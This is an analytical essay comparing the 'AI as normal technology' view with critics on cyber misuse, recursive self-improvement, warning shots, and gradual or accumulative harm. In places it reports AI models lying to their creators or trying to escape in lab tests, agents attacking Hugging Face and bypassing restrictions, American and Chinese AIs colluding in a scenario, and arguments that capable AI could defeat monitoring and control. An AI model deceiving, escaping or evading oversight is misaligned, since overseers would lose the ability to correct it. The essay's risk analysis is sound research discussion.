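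Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply that attackers can skip slow organisational adoption. A criminal group can download a model and use it the same day, but defenders often have to go through the slow process. A hospital that wants to use AI to find weaknesses in its network must choose a product, pay for it, get approval, train its staff and fix what they find without interrupting care. Slow diffusion may protect workers from sudden unemployment but leave hospitals exposed to attackers who adopted the technology first.

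Kapoor and Narayanan do not conclude from this that governments need extraordinary powers. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm, if it burdens companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such interventions, but they want a stronger justification the more of these criteria an intervention meets.

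Kapoor and Narayanan also give historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that in its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied to people who had knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations removed those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan give dynamite as a counterexample, since terrorist attacks with it helped bring about an expansion of government surveillance that people accepted.

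The encryption case shows that governments can overestimate a danger and restrict something valuable. But it is a limited guide to AI, because encryption mainly protects information, and defenders needed it at least as much as criminals did. Thompson worries about capabilities that defenders may need less than criminals do. Kapoor and Narayanan do not show that defenders will have the advantage in every such case. They expect AI to upset the balance in cybersecurity again, perhaps only temporarily, and they say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

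### How much time a restriction buys

Toner agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that permanent nonproliferation would fail, but she gives more weight to temporary delay. She distinguishes the frontier (the best models at any time) from a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, so governments can track the few organisations that can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly after someone first reaches it. A capability that initially requires a world-class computing cluster may need only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

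Attackers need only a fixed level of AI capability, which becomes easier to reach over time. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until governments had to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She proposes treating the time before a dangerous capability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer", which begins when people can clearly foresee the capability. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by getting better at forecasting.

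Current estimates put open models only a few months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The average gap on its general capabilities index was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

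Open models lag slightly more on tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* relays AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare, and notes that open models are much cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) gives a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

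These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. Even a lag of a few months can leave a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed US models. CAISI and UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

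Kapoor and Narayanan use a gap of at most a few months to argue that nonproliferation can gain very little time. However, the gap reflects current policy, which lets Chinese companies publish their models freely. A worldwide ban on open weights might gain more time, but it would need the kind of enforcement they warn about. It would also need China's cooperation, since the open models in these tests are Chinese. American and Chinese experts have at least discussed working together against misuse by non-state actors, in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects their essays on whether such cooperation would be feasible.

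A rough calculation with invented rates shows how the length of the buffer matters. Suppose that each month a tenth of the organisations still vulnerable to a new kind of attack fix the problem. After four months, 34% of them are safe, and after seven months, 52%. If a fifth fixed it each month instead, 59% would be safe after four months. Doubling the rate of defence thus helps about as much as doubling the buffer to eight months, which would protect 57% at the slower rate. This suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are right to focus on defence, and that even a short buffer is valuable, though mainly when defenders are using it.

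Technology companies tend to fix things quickly, so the organisations still vulnerable at the end would probably include a disproportionate number of small hospitals and local governments. The gap between the two publications on Epic's sepsis tool was at least twice as long as the lag AISI measured for the Chinese models.

### What defenders and governments have done with the time

In 2026, AI companies began giving defenders a head start by restricting some of their most capable systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model for defensive security work. Axios reported in September that OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Both arrangements resemble Toner's buffer, with private companies choosing who gets access.

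Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. A useful measure of a programme's success would be how many vulnerable organisations had installed the fixes before attackers could get an equally capable open model. The number of partners, or even the number of flaws they find, would be a poor measure.

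The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for open access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right, since Hugging Face, unlike most hospitals, employs AI experts who can put a new model to work in an emergency.

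Kapoor and Narayanan call the US federal government's response on resilience underwhelming. In May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, which people on both sides of the debate support. They mention a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks, but it contained only recommendations. The White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed models but, The Next Web reports, apparently not yet open ones, so it may do little about the models that attackers can run without supervision.

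They attribute the lack of progress partly to the fact that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by executive order. The problem predates the current debate about AI. Marchant's *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018), written for the International Risk Governance Council, explains that agencies in most countries must go through slow and burdensome procedures whenever they change course. Scholars had proposed more adaptive systems, but governments had generally not adopted them.

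This is a serious problem for a policy that depends on institutions reacting quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government too disorganised to help hospitals secure their networks would also struggle to control the global spread of AI. But restricting a few domestic companies for several months is much easier than enforcing permanent nonproliferation worldwide, and a weak government might manage only the easier task.

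### Where adaptation may not be enough

Toner warns that her proposal might fail if AI advances very quickly. Governments could face several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, because companies' tests had made the capability foreseeable. Her list of possible responses included stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many strains, all of which take time to develop or build.

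She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience with the misuse of new technologies but none with controlling machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work for the second problem. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because they expect secure infrastructure and other downstream defences to protect against misaligned AI as well as human attackers. That seems reasonable for an AI agent about as capable as the attackers defenders already face, but it is less reassuring for a much more capable system that can look for weaknesses in all the defences at once, especially if no earlier attack has exposed those weaknesses.

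## The view that the decisive failure may give no usable warning

Defences improve through practice, but two groups of critics think the practice may not come in time. The AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, expect the most important progress to happen inside a few companies, before outsiders have much to learn from. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect a sufficiently capable AI to avoid mistakes that would warn people. These arguments are separate, because fast progress could still produce obvious failures and an AI could give no sign of danger even if progress were slow.

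### How AI could speed up its own development

AI companies already use their models to write code, prepare data and run experiments, while people choose what to work on and judge the results. Recursive self-improvement begins when this help makes the next model arrive sooner. The new model is better at research, so it takes over more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. In the last stage, models also choose the research questions, and they design and train their successors without people.

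Companies have not reached that stage. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) summarises Anthropic's view that current systems are far along in carrying out research but limited in choosing which problems matter. Narayanan and Kapoor titled an August 2026 essay on two case studies "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". But some people at the companies expect AI to take over the rest of the work. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) says he has reluctantly come to believe that AI will do all AI research, and that the future after that is almost impossible to forecast. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, says in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI.

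The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest use of this argument against Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects the loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to end with models so capable that any list of things AI cannot do becomes irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over research gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees, since even a very steep exponential curve is continuous. It compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but dangerous to ski. Narayanan told Cotra that he expected plenty of warning because progress would be continuous by default. His critics accept that progress will be continuous but dispute how much will change in the time people take to respond.

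To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before.

| Months needed for generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up all of the work | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| AI speeds up only half of it | 12 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

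In the first row, work on the fourth generation starts after about 26 months, and the fourth and all later generations together take less than 14 months. An institution that took 14 months to respond to a failure in the third generation, as long as the gap between the publications on Epic's sepsis tool, would finish after the whole process was over. The formula also fits infinitely many generations into those last 14 months, which is impossible, so something has to slow the process down eventually. In the second row, half of the original 12 months goes on work that AI cannot speed up, such as long training runs. Every generation therefore takes at least six months, and the same response would finish less than two generations after the failure.

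Outsiders might see little of this. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the companies that build AI are also its first important users. They face little regulation and know their own models well, so little stops them from using the newest one immediately. A hospital could still be testing a much older model when the decisive one appears, and nobody would learn anything about the new model from those tests.

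The group also doubts that companies introduce AI as carefully as the paperclip-robot example requires. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok received an untested update on the social network X, with an instruction to avoid political correctness. It called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The episode is good evidence against the assumption that companies deploy AI in stages, since a firm immediately gave an untested system a huge audience. But it doesn't illustrate failure without warning well, because anyone on the site could see what had gone wrong, and over-literal obedience is the flaw that Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to reveal.

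### Limits that better design may not remove

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a brilliantly designed AI would need knowledge from the world that design cannot supply. Learning whether a drug or an economic policy works requires trials on people, and societies limit how quickly such trials can expand. Much of what organisations know is not written down. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of driving on real roads had to be safe enough to justify a larger one.

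The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also lists limits on AI research. Researchers need expensive chips, and they tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Automated researchers could therefore produce a lot of work without finding the next important method. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their 2025 guide on AI as Normal Technology that they now see many more unsolved research problems on the way to self-improvement than they did before.

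Other writers also expect the loop to be slower than the AI Futures Project does. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points to a possible shortage of data. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster model improvement from effects on society, and suggests that better capabilities will remove fewer of the barriers between the two than people often assume.

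The AI Futures Project answers that most of these limits reflect how inefficiently current AI learns. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. The group sees no reason AI should stop at human efficiency, and suggests that a more efficient system could learn a lot about people from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. A reader who supports the group's overall case objected that learners may rely on abilities that evolution took a very long time to build, in which case they needed more than a few months of practice.

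Better learning would probably reduce some of the external limits but not others. A drug trial has to last long enough for patients to recover or not, however clever the researcher. But AI research happens mostly on computers that the companies doing it own or rent. The external limits are therefore strongest for curing diseases and reorganising factories, and weakest for writing better AI software, which is where the AI Futures Project's argument depends on fast progress. Chips are the main exception. Better algorithms can make some experiments unnecessary, but new chip factories would still take time to build.

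A very capable AI would still have to affect the world outside its data centre. The AI Futures Project expects the AI to help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that people will keep deciding how much power AI gets and that AI will not become unusually persuasive.

Their guide says that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to the system. The argument from external limits is therefore partly a prediction and partly a recommendation, because some of those limits last only if people maintain them. The time a drug takes to work limits an AI whatever anyone decides, but a rule that keeps a model away from the company's training systems works only while the company enforces it. A company that wants AI to do its research has to relax that rule.

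Neither side has yet shown what its argument requires. The AI Futures Project would have to show that automation shortens the whole research cycle, including the parts that depend on chips, and that AI can turn skill gained on computers into power elsewhere before people intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that the limits take effect before AI can do enormous harm, and that they hold against a system looking for ways around them. Evidence that the economy is changing slowly would not be enough, since a dangerous AI might not need the economy to change.

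The two sides also disagree about defences. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and secure infrastructure are useful while AI is about as capable as people, and in one branch of its scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity enough time to survive. It expects these defences to fail against much more capable AI, because ordinary computer security assumes that some components, such as a spam filter, are certainly not working against the defender. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its employees, so it puts a lot of effort into checking their loyalty.

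The argument about the offence-defence balance has a gap, because better AI helps defenders only if it works for them. In the worst branch of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other instead. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that this objection is weaker if only some systems are misaligned.

### Why a dangerous AI might not make a clumsy mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that extra time would necessarily produce the right kind of failure. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book, they answer the title question with "Maybe". They do not rule out alarming incidents, but they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would be too capable to bungle an attempt and leave people a chance to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive would then almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

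They also argue that harm need not grow in step with capability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. People might see only minor oddities while AI is still weak enough to stop.

People could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might conclude that the danger was misuse all along, and that they should hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that it was too stupid to notice the trick and that they need a smarter one. Both responses might reduce the risk of another such attack, but neither would make anyone better at controlling a superintelligent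 AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies deal with failure more like medieval alchemists than like NASA's engineers. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, the engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. They could do this because they understood every component, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. The alchemists saw their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was poisoning them. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

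Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to warnings. Around 2010, some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done such things in laboratory tests, and they describe the response as "a collective shrug". Each incident was easy to dismiss because it happened rarely or in a contrived setting, and when a slightly more competent attempt followed, it was no longer news.

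Even a huge shock may not lead to the obvious correction. Biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks before COVID-19, and researchers still dispute whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have ended the riskiest experiments on viruses, but such research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. They also mention that the United States responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001, in part by toppling the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Some officials had already wanted to do that, and what people learn from a disaster depends partly on which plans they had ready beforehand.

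The claim about clumsy mistakes is the most important part of this case and the hardest to assess. It holds only if AI gains several abilities at about the same time. An AI that was excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether people were watching could fail in a way that taught people a lot. Current systems are uneven like this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled enough to break into a company, but they were discovered. But they had no apparent plan to take over anything, so the attack is little guide to how a more strategic system would behave.

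Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that AI passes quickly from being easy to stop to being unstoppable. If there is a long period in between, some systems will probably try something harmful and fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works only if that period is long and people recognise the failures as early versions of something worse.

The comparison with alchemists also has a weakness, because some defences work even if nobody understands the cause of a failure. The circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash are an example. But regulators knew they wanted to stop sudden falls in prices. It would be much harder to set a limit for an AI whose dangerous behaviour nobody had seen before and which looked normal until it was too late.

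### Whether a speculative risk can wait for evidence

If warnings may not come, people have to decide how much to prepare without them. Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment a speculative risk, like the asteroid YR4 and unlike nuclear war. They mean that the uncertainty about it is epistemic, which research can remove, rather than stochastic, which research probably can't.

The AI Futures Project considers this distinction between nuclear war and AI catastrophe incoherent. It argues that someone with complete foreknowledge would put the chance of either at 0% or 100%, and that everyone else has to use judgement to estimate both. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two skilled teams gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold.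 The group admits that AI risk is harder to estimate but thinks the difference is one of degree.

Asking whether evidence can arrive in time is more useful than distinguishing between kinds of uncertainty. Astronomers could settle whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the earth because, years in advance, an asteroid that was going to hit would be in a measurably different place from one that was going to miss. A misaligned AI might not look different from a safe one that far ahead of a failure.

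Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a future kind of AI is catastrophically misaligned. If a misaligned one would cause a visible incident before the catastrophe 80% of the time, and a safe one never would, then a period without incidents should lower the estimate to about 2%. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right and the chance of a visible incident is only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. So people who disagree about how likely warnings are will also disagree about how much a lack of warnings should lower their estimate.

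Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use starting estimates like that 10% at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to go on, and so can offer only personal judgement. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong records as forecasters. Estimates near the extremes of the two groups differed by a factor of at least 100.

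A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can estimate very rare risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. This is a strong argument against trusting high estimates because of who made them. But without comparable events to check, a good record also cannot establish that the risk is tiny.

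Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones, because the same physical process produces both. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this method does not carry over to AI. If so, we could not estimate the likelihood of a very large AI failure from many small ones. They could still defend the normal-technology view by arguing that small failures help people make systems safer, since an engineer can fix a fault without knowing how often it would cause a disaster. But they can't treat a long series of harmless failures as evidence that the worst ones are unlikely.

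The AI Futures Project's main example of the danger of waiting is from early 2020. On 3 March, Tyler Cowen described two groups who disagreed about the coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes are usually unlikely, even if they could not say why this one was. Cowen was unsure but leaned towards the growthers. The AI Futures Project argues that the conditions for a pandemic were plainly there and that governments should have acted on their best guess. If infections double every four days, they grow about 38-fold during a three-week wait for proof.

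The comparison with the pandemic is a good answer to anyone who treats an unproven risk as if it were zero, but it is a weaker guide to AI. In early 2020, officials could count infections, and they knew from earlier epidemics how infections lead to deaths. Researchers can measure how fast AI improves, but they have no comparable knowledge of how improvement would lead to a loss of control. The AI Futures Project anticipates part of this objection and replies that many people dismissed the pandemic as speculative at the time, even though there had been earlier ones. They did, but the fact that people ignored good evidence then doesn't show that the evidence about AI is equally good. Some scares also came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, which the group itself mentions.

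Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend ignoring speculative risks, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is inferring this. Their 2024 essay opens by conceding that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. They oppose restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. In May 2026, they added that precaution needs an even stronger justification when a less restrictive measure could address the same risk.

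Proponents of the normal-technology view are right that a median from a forecasting tournament is a weak basis for a costly law. However, an unreliable estimate does not make the risk small, and they don't demand precise probabilities for everything. They worry about AI eroding social trust, and the AI Futures Project points out that there is no precise model for that either. Cheap preparations can make sense across a wide range of probabilities. It is harder to decide on expensive measures that would have to begin before any warning came, and the asteroid and pandemic examples don't show how to make that decision.

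Both sides support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the AI Futures Project considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". These measures matter most if the AI Futures Project is right about where progress will happen, because a report from inside a company can reach regulators before any customer has used the model. They would help much less with the failure Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because employees can report only what they have noticed.

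## Views that expect gradual harm but doubt it will be corrected

Some critics agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change society slowly, but they don't expect people to correct the harm along the way. They argue that people may see much of the damage as it happens and still lose the ability to repair it. This could happen without a sudden takeover or an AI that hides its intentions.

### Accumulative risk

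In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage spreads because the parts depend on each other. Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040, when deepfakes have destroyed trust in public information, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and attackers can use huge networks of insecure household devices. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. A society without the earlier damage might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and governments are too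 busy with their own crises to coordinate.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose AI does 6 points of damage a year. Institutions repair a quarter of the accumulated damage each year while the total is small, but their repair rate falls by one percentage point for every 4 points of damage. The total then levels off at 40, where institutions repair 15% of it a year, or 6 points, as much as AI adds. A shock of 25 points in the first few years would make no lasting difference, but the same shock after the total had reached 40 would push it past 60, beyond which damage grows faster than institutions can repair it.

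The total damage would level off if AI did 6 points a year, but not if it did 7. After ten years the totals would be 27 and 33, and both would still be growing, but more slowly each year, so people could not tell from a decade of manageable harm which path they were on.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. That makes a global collapse more plausible, although the same connections let countries help each other recover. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that warn when society approaches a critical threshold, but she leaves finding those thresholds to future work.

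### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that could happen without an attacker or a final crisis. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. People have some explicit control through voting and consumer choice, but much of their influence is implicit. Companies pay wages because they need workers, who spend their pay on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictatorship needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

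If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, people lose much of that influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The economy could be growing and crime falling, so the problem would be hard to see in the usual statistics.

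Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Fixing one system can also weaken another. A government that taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income would protect living standards, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

This argument requires AI to replace people in nearly all kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, and they think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to make business sense. If so, companies and states will continue to need people. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for close supervision to be effective. The argument therefore depends largely on whether human supervision remains worth paying for.

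In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes the harm worse. People who lose their jobs or autonomy may organise against AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in their 2023 dispute with the studios. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way.

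This is a good reason to doubt that people would give up control without resisting, but it doesn't show that their resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that kind of leverage.

### Harm without a clear cause

People can't correct a harm if they don't know what is causing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between transport and social media illustrates why this matters. Poor safety hurt self-driving car companies. Cruise, for example, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival. On social media, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces were arguably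 not enough to align these companies' revenues with the public benefit.

Part of the difficulty is that small effects are hard to detect statistically. Suppose a chatbot raised the share of its users who develop some psychological problem from 5% to 5.5%. Researchers would need about 31,000 users and 31,000 non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to check whether people already at risk were more likely to use the chatbot. As chatbots spread, comparable non-users would become harder to find.

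Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, looked for this kind of diffuse harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated tool to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers mostly could not observe what users did afterwards.

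In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the models, changes in users' trust, or a different mix of people leaving ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is worrying because a company that used such feedback to train its models to please users could make the problem worse. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and outside researchers rarely have comparable data.

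### Failures that come to seem normal

Even when people know the cause of a failure, they may get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found heat damage on one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and they found more after several later flights. They studied the damage, decided that the risk was acceptable, and kept flying. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed the rules, but their idea of an acceptable result gradually changed.

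The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. Managers approved the launch anyway. The presidential commission on the accident later found that NASA's own records showed signs of heat damage to the O-rings on 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, and on every colder one.

Challenger is a difficult case for the normal-technology view because most of the conditions for learning were present. The small failures resembled the large one, and NASA had noticed them, knew which part was at fault, and had more than four years to respond. NASA redesigned the joints before it flew the shuttle again, but it didn't keep applying the broader lesson about acting on small failures. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.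 Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights.

AI companies could make the same mistake if their agents repeatedly bypass restrictions without doing serious damage. A fixed outside standard would help, since the people who run a system are the most likely to get used to its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor give an encouraging example from aviation, where companies that use AI have had to meet existing safety standards because regulators can penalise those that don't.

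### Dependence before the evidence arrives

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time people find out, they depend on it so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive.

Jedlička illustrates this kind of lock-in with the width of railway tracks. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Once a country has built its tracks and trains to one width, it can't switch cheaply, even if another width would have been better.

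Companies could become dependent on AI if they stop training people who can do the work without it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that cutting junior jobs saves money now but reduces the supply of future experts. Kulveit and colleagues think this could begin before AI can do the work, because firms and workers won't invest in skills they expect AI to replace. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of a similar risk in the armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority.

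Slow diffusion doesn't necessarily solve Collingridge's dilemma, because people can come to depend on a technology before there is clear evidence of its harms. If a harm takes ten years to become clear and an industry comes to depend on the product in five, people will learn of the harm too late, even though nothing happened suddenly.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the other side of the dilemma, that rules made too early can freeze products and business models before anyone knows which uses are dangerous. For example, a law that classifies all AI in insurance as high-risk might regulate software that reads scanned forms as strictly as software that decides claims. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available. For AI, that might mean keeping enough skilled staff to run a hospital or a power grid without it, which would cost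 money every year and look wasteful until those staff were needed.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor respond

Narayanan and Kapoor take slow harm seriously. They write that if AI is normal technology, systemic risks such as inequality, mass surveillance, and the decline of the free press are far more important than catastrophic ones. They expect people and organisations to cause these harms by using AI to pursue their own interests. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, because it brought harsh working conditions and exploitation as cities grew.

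"AI as Normal Technology" says its shift of focus toward gradual harms roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risk, with two differences. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario depends largely on attackers, whereas the paper's concern is "the current path of capitalism". The paper also considers these harms unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

Their main remedy for uncertainty is better evidence. They want governments to monitor AI use, risks and failures, if necessary through "evidence-seeking policies", meaning regulation that reveals such information. They also recommend funding research on how attackers actually use AI, telling researchers what evidence policymakers would find useful, and considering how any AI policy affects the supply of evidence. For example, open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, but it may be easier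 to monitor how people use closed ones.

This would help most with harms that are hard to trace. It would help less with normalization, since NASA had plenty of evidence of problems with the O-rings and still launched Challenger. Incident reports would probably miss gradual disempowerment entirely, because a company replacing its managers with AI wouldn't count as an incident. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking trends instead, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. They don't yet know at what point a loss of human influence becomes critical, so governments might not know when to act even with good measurements.

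### What the two sides agreed

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The statement came from a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

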